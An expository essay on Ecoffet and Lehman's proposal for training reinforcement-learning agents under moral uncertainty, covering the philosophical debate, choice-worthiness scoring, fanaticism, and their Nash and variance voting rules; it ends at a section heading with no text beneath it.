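# Adrien Ecoffet's case for training AI agents under moral uncertainty

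## The argument for a morally uncertain agent

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. It differs from uncertainty about facts, such as which disease a patient has. A doctor who knows all the facts may still be unsure how much an animal's suffering counts against a person's. Philosophers have asked how a morally uncertain person should act, and Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman asked how to train a machine to act under the same uncertainty.

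Ecoffet is a machine-learning researcher who worked at Uber AI Labs and then at OpenAI. He and his co-author did the work on moral uncertainty at Uber, but both had moved to OpenAI by the time it appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) set out to apply philosophers' proposals about moral uncertainty to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reinforcement learning had already produced superhuman Go players, but household tasks, unlike games, don't come with a score. A robotic vacuum cleaner can clean the floor but break a vase or hurt the cat in the process. Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines, has often dealt with this problem by picking one moral theory and implementing it.

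The paper relies mainly on two moral theories, utilitarianism and deontology. Under utilitarianism, people should do what produces the most well-being, so a utilitarian might lie to save a life. Under deontology, whether an action is right depends on whether it obeys certain duties and prohibitions, so a deontologist with a rule against lying might tell the truth even if someone dies as a result. In many deontological theories, causing a harm is also worse than failing to prevent it, while utilitarians often see no difference. An agent's credence in a theory is its degree of belief that the theory is correct. Credences sum to one, so an agent might have 80% credence in utilitarianism and 20% in deontology.

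### The premises

Ecoffet and Lehman do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI agents that work in the real world will face decisions with moral weight.
2. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so training an agent to behave ethically needs a reward that encodes some view of what is ethical.
3. No moral theory commands agreement, among philosophers or in society at large.
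4. An agent that maximises the reward set by a single theory can behave in extreme ways.
5. So the agent should weigh several theories, each according to its credence.

Few people would dispute premise 1, given self-driving cars. Premise 2 reflects a choice of method and leaves out systems that infer what people want without using a named moral theory. Ecoffet and Lehman support premise 3 by pointing to the lack of consensus. They add that attempts to unify the theories, such as Derek Parfit's, are controversial too.

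That establishes disagreement but not uncertainty. A convinced utilitarian could accept premise 3 and still train a utilitarian machine. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give three reasons for convinced people to doubt themselves. First, ethics is hard, and one mistake in a long chain of judgements can change the verdict. Second, equally thoughtful and well-read people reach different conclusions. Third, people are overconfident. Subjects who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. That finding comes from questions with checkable answers, so it applies to ethics only by analogy, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge.

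The experiments bear on premise 4. Ecoffet and Lehman write that their results "illustrate" how uncertainty can help curb extreme behaviour, and that verb is accurate. The tests are small simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people and the agent can divert it towards someone else. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores for both theories, and their version of deontology ranks doing nothing highest however many people are on the track. An agent trained on that theory alone goes to extremes because of those scores. The experiments therefore show that a second theory can restrain a theory built in this way, but not how often a more carefully specified theory would need restraining.

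The step to the conclusion also assumes that an agent ought to act on its moral credences at all. Ecoffet and Lehman take this assumption from philosophy without defending it, and they conclude cautiously that moral uncertainty "may be necessary" if a real-world agent is to act ethically. Their slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, which Ecoffet presented at the conference, include the unqualified statement that agents should take uncertainty about ethics into account. In both the paper and the talk, the stated aim is only to get other researchers working on a neglected problem. Neither offers a solution to alignment, the wider problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

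### Where the idea comes from

MacAskill and colleagues trace the question of how to act under moral uncertainty to Catholic theologians, who long debated what to do when the Church Fathers disagreed. These theologians included Bartolomé de Medina in the sixteenth century and Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth. Modern philosophers mostly neglected the question. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted one book and fewer than twenty articles that treated it at length.

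The book was Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). On one critic's reading, Lockhart advises people to minimise their chance of acting wrongly. Ecoffet and Lehman draw most on William MacAskill's Oxford thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), which covers whether different theories' scores can share a unit and how to handle theories that rank actions without scoring them. Much of the 2020 book grew out of the thesis, and Toby Ord, who co-wrote that book, commented on Ecoffet and Lehman's preprint.

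An example from the book shows why minimising the chance of wrongdoing is not enough. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving Anne the whole vial would save her but leave her with a disability, at a welfare of 50. Giving it all to Charlotte would cure her completely, at a welfare of 100. Giving each of them half would leave both alive at a welfare of 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

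| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Average at 50% credence each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so anyone who only minimises the chance of acting wrongly must rule it out. Yet splitting seems sensible, because each alternative has an even chance of being gravely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the severity of a wrong matters as well as its probability. Their default rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which means weighting the score each theory gives an option by the credence in that theory, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. The calculation is easy here because both of Susan's views can be scored in units of welfare. Utilitarianism and deontology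 have no obvious common unit, and much of Ecoffet and Lehman's paper addresses this problem.

### The objection that moral beliefs do not matter

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to take moral uncertainty into account when deciding what to do. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, holds that what people should do is independent of what they think they should do. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure, but not certain, that an unmarked bottle holds sweetener rather than arsenic. Weatherson thinks she would do something seriously wrong by using it, because she would be risking lives. Martha is fairly sure, but not certain, that eating steak is permissible. Weatherson thinks that if it is, she does nothing wrong by ordering it, and her doubts make no difference.

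Weatherson supports this with a logical argument. If it is wrong to choose something that might be wrong when a safe option is available, then anyone who accepts that principle and has the slightest doubt about eating meat can deduce that eating it is wrong. Merely doubting the answer to a hard moral question would then be enough to settle it, which is absurd. Defenders of the principle can avoid this conclusion by calling the risky choice irrational instead of wrong. But Weatherson also objects that people who hedged against moral error would be guilty of moral fetishism, meaning that they would be moved by rightness as such when they ought to be moved by the people and animals affected.

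Harman (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that people's moral credences don't settle how they should act. If they did, someone wholly convinced of a vile doctrine should act on it and would be blameless for doing so. Harman denies that conviction excuses anyone, but grants that this premise is controversial. In one of Harman's cases, Bob has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter. He has lately been listening to a speaker who holds that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he now gives that view 10% credence. If the wrong is grave enough on the speaker's view, a morally cautious Bob would break his promise. Harman thinks he should keep it, but accepts that how plausible this seems depends partly on the disputed question of whether holding a false moral view excuses someone. Harman also concludes that how to compare the scores of rival theories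 is not morally important, which would make Ecoffet and Lehman's main technical problem pointless.

Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, adds that moral ignorance, unlike factual ignorance, is arguably no excuse, because moral truths are accessible in principle while facts may not be.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" has more than one sense. Susan can conclude that she ought to split the drug even though every view she takes seriously forbids it. Because that conclusion gives her no reason to revise either view, it must be a different kind of claim from the ones the views make. This "ought" may be a higher-level moral one, or it may be a matter of rationality, since someone who prefers doing right to doing wrong, and small wrongs to large ones, can choose well or badly given those preferences. On the charge of fetishism, they reply that a decent person can care about the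 animals and also about getting the morality right. They also point out that Weatherson accepts that one may avoid an action because it might be cowardly or might be free riding, which already allows uncertainty about values to guide choices.

The remaining case is Bob's. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) answers Harman by considering the credences people ought to have instead of the ones they do have. It may be that Bob ought not to give the speaker 10% credence.

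The objection seems somewhat weaker when the agent is a machine. Somebody has to write the reward before training starts, and the advice to follow the true theory, whichever that is, does not help them write it. But the case of Bob still matters, because every theory that receives some credence influences what the agent does, whether or not it deserves to. Ecoffet and Lehman leave the credences to be set by the designer's own beliefs or by a survey of the people concerned, and Sepielli's answer helps only if those credences are well founded.

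### From one choice to a sequence

Ecoffet and Lehman also extend the philosophy to sequences of decisions. In MacAskill's thesis, as they describe it, theories have preferences over options that correspond to possible worlds. A trained agent has to take a long series of small actions instead of picking a world, and each action affects both what happens and which moral decisions the agent will face later.

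To handle this they replace the usual reward with one choice-worthiness function per theory. The function Wᵢ(s, a, s′) is the score that theory i gives to taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. In an example from the slides, doing nothing about the trolley scores −5 for utilitarianism and 0 for deontology. The long-run value of an action to theory i, its Q-value, is the expected sum of these scores:

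Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Wᵢ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γᵢWᵢ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γᵢ²Wᵢ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …], where s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

The discount factor γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. In the experiments it is 1, so they count in full. The later actions a₁, a₂ and so on come from the compromise policy that all the theories jointly determine, so each theory's scores must be calculated without assuming that its preferred action will be taken at the next step.

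One of the trolley cases shows why a theory's score for an action should reflect what the agent will actually do next. The agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man on to the track, but must first lie to a guard who is protecting him. The lie doesn't matter under utilitarianism, while under deontology it is wrong, though far less wrong than the push. If the utilitarian score for lying assumes that the push will follow, the utilitarian vote will favour the lie but may then be outvoted on the push. The agent would then have lied without saving anyone, which neither theory favours.

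An agent that learns by trial and error needs a rule for choosing its next action. A philosopher might suggest that it compare whole plans instead, and MacAskill and colleagues do allow an option to be a plan of action. But the number of possible plans multiplies with every step.

### The paper on open-ended AI

Another paper from the Uber period, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), is relevant to premise 4. It discusses open-ended search, which sets up conditions for continual innovation, as biological evolution does, instead of optimising directly for one result. It distinguishes between what the designer wants, the incentives the designer writes into the search, and the incentives the resulting agents acquire. These can differ. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction but produced humans who use birth control and care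 about justice.

Ecoffet and colleagues contrast this with a standard worry in AI safety, that a powerful AI tied to even a slightly flawed objective may have an incentive to do extreme and disastrous things. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that turns the planet's resources into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips. A moral theory with a small error looks like such an objective when it is a strong optimiser's whole reward. This resemblance arguably supports premise 4 better than the trolley experiments do, though Ecoffet and colleagues do not make the connection or propose moral uncertainty as the remedy.

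Ecoffet and his co-authors suggest that in open-ended search, it may even be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them, as humans have partly gone beyond evolution's. Whether that would be safe depends in part on moral realism, the view that ethical rules can be objective truths. If realism is true, they think it more likely that search could produce agents able to reason their way to the same moral judgements. They don't take a position on whether realism is true, and they make few confident recommendations. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, expected the safety work to be the same kind of work as for ordinary deep reinforcement learning, though different in difficulty.

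An agent with fixed credences fits this suggestion badly, because it stays tied to a mixture of objectives that its designer chose, and a mixture of flawed theories can itself be flawed. Ecoffet and Lehman come closer to the idea in the closing discussion of their 2021 paper, where they mention the ambitious goal of building an agent that revises its own credences or derives new moral theories.

Ecoffet does not seem to have pursued this work since. ML Anthology's page *Ecoffet, Adrien* lists two conference papers after 2021, the first of which is on learning to act from unlabelled online video. The second, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), is from an OpenAI project on whether weak AI models can supervise much stronger ones, and moral uncertainty does not appear in its abstract. There is also no known interview or essay in which Ecoffet returns to the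 idea.

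## Choosing the moral theories and their weights

A designer who accepts the case for moral uncertainty has to decide which theories the agent will weigh, how to express each one in numbers, and how much credence to give each.

### Turning a theory into scores

Ecoffet and Lehman assume that each theory's choice-worthiness function, Wᵢ(s, a, s′), is complete, meaning it scores every action in every situation, and cardinal, meaning the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. In the basic trolley problem, the utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed, so diverting the trolley towards a lone bystander scores −1 and letting it hit the X people on the main track scores −X. The deontological score includes only harm that the agent causes, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

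These scores have no fixed unit. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change how it ranks the options, so a deontology that gives −10 for diverting the trolley is the same theory as one that gives −1. The difference matters only when someone adds the scores to another theory's.

All the theories share the compromise policy, so raising the credence in one theory can change the Q-values, or expected long-run scores, of the others. Ecoffet and Lehman also allow each theory its own discount factor, because how much the future should count relative to the present is a moral question.

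Some theories, as MacAskill and colleagues explain, only rank actions, without implying how much better one is than another. For these, Ecoffet and Lehman follow MacAskill's thesis in suggesting the Borda count, a voting method that gives an action one point for every action ranked below it. If a theory ranks doing nothing above diverting the trolley, and diverting it above pushing a man in front of it, the three actions score 2, 1 and 0. The method spaces the scores evenly, even though the theory's defenders may think pushing is far worse than diverting. Other theories give one duty absolute priority over another, so that no amount of good under the second can make up for a breach of the first. For these, Ecoffet and Lehman point to a branch of reinforcement learning that handles objectives in strict order of priority.

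Writing the functions is easy in a small simulated grid, where the program records who was harmed and who caused it. In the real world, an agent would have to recognise bodily harm or the risk of it, the emotional reactions of people and animals, and breaches of laws and social norms. Ecoffet and Lehman call this a substantial challenge. They suggest first adapting existing video games so that the welfare and rights of the other characters count towards the score.

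### Using language models to score actions

A language model can score an action from a written description, so nobody has to write the scores by hand. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, used this idea to build a system called AMULED. They first train an agent on a task with no moral content. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads a description of each situation and rates the available actions by dividing a total belief of 1 among them. It does this separately from five perspectives: consequentialism (judging actions by their results), deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. A formula merges the five sets of beliefs into a reward, and the agent trains on that reward with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

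In one test, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk. The room holds five crying babies and six sleeping ones, and the robot soothes or wakes a baby by moving onto its square. In the other, a car on a five-lane road has to avoid collisions and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. In the abstract of a later version, Dubey and co-authors report that the moral training led the robot to attend to 63.1% more crying babies and disturb 60.3% fewer sleeping ones, though its path was 5.1% longer. The car rescued 38.4% more grandmothers than agents trained on human feedback did.

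That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the "human" feedback came from programs that followed set ethical rules. In the milk task, a simple hand-written reward of +1 for a crying baby and −1 for a sleeping one did better than AMULED. GPT-4o-mini also made spatial mistakes. It would write that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it was wrong, then go right anyway, even when going up led to the milk just as quickly. The larger GPT-4o did better, so these mistakes may be due more to the use of a small model from 2024 than to the method.

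AMULED's weighting is a more basic problem for anyone who wants a morally uncertain agent. AMULED doesn't give the theories fixed credences. It uses a formula from engineering that combines readings from several sensors and gives less weight to any reading that conflicts with the rest. That makes sense for a faulty sensor, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be correct. Each theory's beliefs also always add up to 1, so they can't represent one decision as mattering more than another.

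*MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, leaves even more to the language model. For each situation, the model picks from a list of ways to handle moral uncertainty. It can commit to one theory, compare several, maximise expected value, choose the least harmful outcome, or assign credibility to the theories and take the most probable answer. The last option would rule out splitting the drug between Susan's two patients, since splitting is certain to be slightly wrong.

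### Where the credences come from

The philosophers whom Ecoffet and Lehman draw on offer little guidance on how to set the credences, whether the designer bases them on personal belief or on a survey. MacAskill and colleagues largely leave aside the question of which credences anyone should have.

Researchers can infer people's moral outlooks from their survey choices, without asking them to name a moral theory. TU Delft reports that Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus put moral uncertainty into practice for an imagined AI system in charge of transport policy. They used a latent class choice model, a statistical method that infers hidden groups of people from their choices. The estimated size of each group can then serve as the credence in that group's moral outlook.

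The meaning of such a number depends on its purpose. In a short abstract, *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Pamela Robinson distinguishes political solutions to moral disagreement, which aim at a fair compromise, from epistemic solutions, which aim at moral truth. In the full paper of the same title, Robinson (2023) calls the first kind compromise solutions and adds a third kind, moral solutions, which apply a theory or set of principles and largely ignore the details of the disagreement.

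Robinson illustrates the distinction with two examples. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact, and Alice's opinion deserves no weight if the cinema is known to be closed. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, they need a fair arrangement because there is no fact to discover. Moral disagreement could warrant either treatment. Robinson classes Ecoffet and Lehman's proposal as epistemic, because they infer from the lack of consensus that the agent should be uncertain.

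Suppose that 60% of the people in a survey favour utilitarianism. For a designer seeking moral truth, this is one piece of evidence, and possibly a poor one. Robinson notes that settling physics by popular vote would produce an inaccurate "folk physics", and ethics may be no different. A designer who wants a fair compromise would give utilitarians 60% of the influence, whether or not they are right. Designers seeking truth could also set the weights by their own beliefs, but this would not be a fair compromise because it gives no one else a say. Ecoffet and Lehman's use of credences fits both aims, since they define a credence as a degree of belief but treat it as a share of an imagined electorate when designing their voting rules.

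Robinson thinks an AI system's decisions should be both morally acceptable and acceptable to the people they affect, so having two aims doesn't fully resolve the matter. Robinson proposes judging methods by their moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and how much is at stake. This risk depends heavily on the quality of the information. A compromise based on healthcare preferences guessed from people's Amazon purchases may be riskier than an epistemic method that consults moral philosophers, but better data could reverse that. The test doesn't favour either source of credences in general, but it gives a designer a reason to ask how a survey was done before using its percentages.

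### Credences that change with the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue against fixed credences because surveys ask about simplified dilemmas and some theories work better than others in a particular setting. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. FROBO can deal with the fire in only one of two rooms. One holds scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, and the other holds an unconscious patient. FROBO's utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but it depends on a hurried forecast, made on a small computer, of whether the blockade will last. The rule that FROBO must save a person in immediate danger doesn't depend on a forecast.

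Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the credences separately for each action. FROBO starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. For the left room, they multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 because the forecast is unreliable, then rescale both credences to add up to 100%. Utilitarianism falls to about 13% and deontology rises to about 87%. For the right room, both theories are reliable, so the credences don't change.

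This adjustment can violate the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if every theory prefers one action to another, the agent should too. In a second version of the case, the theories are act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each action, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise. Both prefer the left room:

| | Act utilitarianism: score (credence) | Two-level utilitarianism: score (credence) | Weighted total |
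|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 (60%) | 4 (40%) | 2.2 |
| Right room | 0 (13%) | 3 (87%) | 2.61 |

FROBO goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, although women did better in each department, because more women applied to the departments hardest to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a fault.

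The paradox depends on where a theory's zero point lies, which has no meaning in Ecoffet and Lehman's framework. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores leaves its preference unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so FROBO goes left. The example also seems to confuse uncertainty about outcomes with uncertainty about moral theories. A utilitarian who distrusts a forecast has a reason to expect less good from saving the insulin, but no obvious reason to doubt utilitarianism. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents should adjust their credences by this formula.

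Ecoffet and Lehman's agent can't revise its own credences, but its designer can change them without retraining it. The agent's neural networks take the credences as an input, alongside the state of the grid, and the training program draws new credences at random for each episode. The agent therefore learns to act under whatever credences the designer later enters. Variance voting, one of the two voting rules, needs another network to estimate how widely each theory's Q-values vary under each set of credences.

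Ecoffet and Lehman use this feature to map the agent's behaviour. They run it at 300 credence settings, each with 300 values for the number of people on the track, and plot where its choice changes. Before debating whether a credence should be 30% or 40%, a designer could use such a map to check whether the difference affects the agent's choice. Adding a theory that was absent from training would still require retraining the agent.

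### Why a simple average fails

With theories and credences in place, the obvious rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness (MEC). In reinforcement learning this is simple, because the credence-weighted total can serve as an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = C₁W₁(s, a, s′) + C₂W₂(s, a, s′) + …

The trouble is that this total depends on the units. Take the trolley problem with five people on the main track, one bystander on the other, and equal credence in the two theories. The last two columns give the average when diverting the trolley costs −1 or −10 under deontology:

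| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Average with −1 | Average with −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | −1 | −1 or −10 | −1 | −5.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The agent diverts the trolley in the first case and does nothing in the second, though the two versions of deontology represent exactly the same preferences. More generally, if C is the credence in utilitarianism and k is the size of the deontological penalty, the agent diverts the trolley when C(X − 1) is greater than (1 − C)k. With five people on the track, the agent diverts it only if C is above 20% when k is 1, but above about 71% when k is 10, so an arbitrary choice of unit can affect the decision more than a careful survey does.

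Ecoffet and Lehman call theories incomparable when their scores have no common unit. Their utilitarianism counts people harmed and their deontology measures how far the agent caused the harm, so in their view there is no fact about which version of the deontological scores is correct. They would still have the designer use MEC to merge theories that share a unit, such as Susan's two views about chimpanzees, into one theory before dealing with the rest.

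They also concede that a common scale might be hard but not impossible to find. Experts could supply scores directly, or say what the agent should do in various dilemmas so that researchers could infer the scale. If an expert with equal credence in both theories thought the agent should divert the trolley to save seven people but not to save five, and had no preference at six, k would be 5. Another expert might well give a different number, and the designer would then have to settle that disagreement too.

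Even when moral theories share a common scale, a theory with very low credence can determine the outcome because its scores are enormous. This problem is called fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of FROBO in a burning apartment building. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. The room on the left has four residents, with an even chance that they have already escaped. Under utilitarianism, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. Under deontology, where leaving a person in plain danger breaks an absolute duty, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. FROBO has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology, but it goes right because the weighted averages are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right.

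Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is always vulnerable to this. For any initial set of theories and actions, and any credence above zero, there is a further theory whose scores are far enough apart to decide the result at that credence.

Szabo and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first is a trimmed mean, which excludes the most extreme scores for each action, up to a set share of credence at each end. This protects against any theory whose credence is below that share. The second is to choose the action with the highest median score. This prevents fanaticism completely, but once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect, however much is at stake for them. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and lean towards moderate trimming.

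Whether fanaticism is a fault depends on where the large numbers come from. If −10,000 only reflects a choice of unit, nothing justifies its influence. But if the scores are comparable, a morally uncertain agent should take even a small chance of a terrible wrong seriously, and it is hard to say when caution becomes fanaticism.

### Proportional say and the splitting of theories

Ecoffet and Lehman respond to incomparability with a principle they call proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. They make this more exact by imagining that the theories vote on what the agent does. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up that budget at the same rate for all of them. The program then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

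Multiplying the budgets by the credences instead can give different results when a designer splits one theory into two. Ecoffet and Lehman show this with an agent that has 40% credence in deontology and 60% in utilitarianism. They assume that a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, so a budget of 0.4 allows a vote of √0.4. In a single trolley problem, each theory uses its whole budget on its favourite action. Deontology casts about 0.63 votes for doing nothing and utilitarianism casts about 0.77 for diverting the trolley, so the agent diverts it.

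Now suppose that the designer learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of deontology and gives each 20%. Both still favour doing nothing. Each has a budget of 0.2 and casts √0.2 votes, so together they cast about 0.89 votes, against the same 0.77 for acting. The agent now does nothing, although no view about the trolley has changed. Because the number of votes is the square root of the budget, two small budgets give more votes than one budget of the same total size.

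Multiplying the votes by credence avoids this. Each form of deontology casts a full-sized vote that counts for 20%, so together they still count for 40%. Ecoffet and Lehman adopt this version because most ethical theories have countless variants, and a new case can always reveal that what looked like one theory is two. Splitting deontology leaves the outcome unchanged only if its variants favor the same options and share the original 40% between them. A designer who divides credence equally among the listed theories would raise deontology from a half to two-thirds by listing it twice, and no voting rule can correct for that.

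## Choosing a voting rule and testing it

Many voting rules could give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Ecoffet and Lehman developed two, Nash voting and variance voting, and tested both on trolley problems. Neither passed every test, and a well-known voting theorem suggests that no rule could have every property they wanted.

### Why no voting rule is perfect

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the theorem in 1950. It concerns rules that combine several rankings into one decision. Applied to moral theories, the desirable properties include:

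- Non-dictatorship: no single theory, fixed in advance, always decides the outcome.
- Pareto efficiency: if every theory prefers action A to action B, the agent does not choose B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agent chooses A when B is available, adding another action does not make it choose B.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule that works without chance can have all of these properties.

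An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how the trouble arises. Jason is choosing between three job applicants: a single mother with no other prospects, a privileged graduate with the best qualifications, and a young man from a poor background who has other offers. His credence is split between three views:

| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | Mother, graduate, young man |
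| Non-consequentialism | 30% | Graduate, young man, mother |
| Consequentialism | 40% | Young man, mother, graduate |

Weighted by credence, the mother beats the graduate 70 to 30, the graduate beats the young man 60 to 40, and the young man beats the mother 70 to 30. MacAskill and colleagues think Jason should hire the young man, because the ranking that puts him first has the most credence. But if the mother withdrew, a majority vote would give the job to the graduate, even though the mother was not going to be hired anyway.

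A designer therefore has to decide which property to give up. Ecoffet and Lehman note that most people who study the question would rather give up independence than Pareto efficiency, since it is hard to defend an action that is worse than another according to every theory.

### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory votes for or against every available action at every step. A vote can be any number, and a negative number is a vote against. Each vote subtracts its absolute value from the theory's budget, which has to last for the whole episode (one run of the simulation). Votes are weighted by the credence in each theory, and the action with the highest total wins.

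The conference slides by Ecoffet and Lehman work through one step:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 20% | 80% |
| Budget before voting | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 |
| Vote on switching the trolley | −2 | 1 |
| Cost | 3 | 1.5 |
| Budget left | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weighted vote on doing nothing | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Weighted vote on switching | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Doing nothing gets −0.2 in total and switching gets 0.4, so the agent switches. Theory 1 spends twice as much as Theory 2 but loses because it has a quarter of the credence. Theories start each episode with equal budgets, so the unequal budgets here are from partway through an episode. If a theory tries to spend more than it has left, the program shrinks its votes to fit, and the theory has no votes for the rest of the episode.

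Each theory has its own neural network to cast its votes, trained by reinforcement learning to maximize that theory's long-run score. The networks adapt to each other during training, with the aim of reaching a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory could do better by changing only its own votes. Such an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as when two countries arm against each other and both end up poorer and no safer. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting satisfies independence but not Pareto efficiency. They also suggest that a theory's network might learn to steer the agent into situations where rival theories have a lot to lose, making them use up their budgets, but they did not test for this.

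### Variance voting

Under Nash voting, a theory can use its whole voting budget on an action it only slightly prefers. Variance voting prevents this by calculating votes from each theory's Q-values (its expected long-run scores), which must first be put on a scale that favours no theory.

Lockhart proposed treating the best options of all theories as equally good and their worst options as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. The absolutist theory forbids lying and puts almost every action at the top or bottom of its scale. If Lockhart's scale is applied across all decisions, a lie is as bad under absolutism as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism. This implies that Sophie should not lie to a murderer at the door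 to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average, because it depends on all the scores rather than just the two extremes.

Ecoffet and Lehman adapt this idea to sequences of decisions. Theory i's vote for action a in situation s is

Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

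where μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value over the k actions available in that situation, and

σᵢ² = E[(1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²]

is the variance of its Q-values, averaged over the situations the agent meets. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total, C₁V₁ + C₂V₂ + …

In the example on the slides, Theory 1 has 20% credence, Q-values of 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, and a σ of 2, so its votes are 0.75 and −0.75. Theory 2 has 80% credence, Q-values of 0 and 1, and a σ of 1, so its votes are −0.5 and 0.5. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.25 for doing nothing and 0.25 for switching.

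Averaging the variance over many situations is essential. If the program rescaled the scores separately for each choice between two actions, every theory with a preference would always vote +1 and −1, whether one life was at stake or a thousand. With the average, a theory's votes are larger in major decisions than in minor ones.

Ecoffet and Lehman also derive this rule from Nash voting. They require each theory's votes to be a rescaled copy of its Q-values, deduct the square of each vote from the theory's budget, and let the theory choose the scale that uses the whole budget. This results in dividing the Q-values by σᵢ. The proof assumes a fixed sequence of situations, which is a strong assumption because an agent's actions normally affect what happens next.

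#### Learning the Q-values

The program also has to learn each theory's Q-values under the policy that the theories share. Q-learning, a standard method, updates the value of an action towards

Wᵢ + γᵢ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

which assumes that theory i will get its favourite action at the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, Variance-SARSA, instead uses

Wᵢ + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. In the trolley problem with the guard, an agent trained by Q-learning often told the lie and then failed to push the large man. With Variance-SARSA this almost never happened, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the rare exceptions to unstable training.

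#### The reduction to a single reward

Once the variances settle, dividing by σᵢ amounts to giving each theory a fixed weight. For given credences, and with the same discount factor for every theory, the agent is then maximising one ordinary reward:

R = (C₁/σ₁)W₁ + (C₂/σ₂)W₂ + …

This is the credence-weighted sum used to maximise expected choice-worthiness, except that each theory's Q-values are now measured in units of their own spread. It is Pareto efficient because an action that every theory scores higher than another must also have a higher weighted total. The proof only works if the same credences apply to every action, an assumption that Szabo and Modgil drop.

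The variances do not always settle. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which two theories with equal credence favor different branches. Whichever branch the agent takes, the situations along it give a lower variance, and so a stronger vote, to the theory that favors the other branch. The agent therefore keeps switching, because each switch reverses the variances. A policy that chose each branch half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that might learn such a policy, but they did not test it. However, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

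### How the experiments worked

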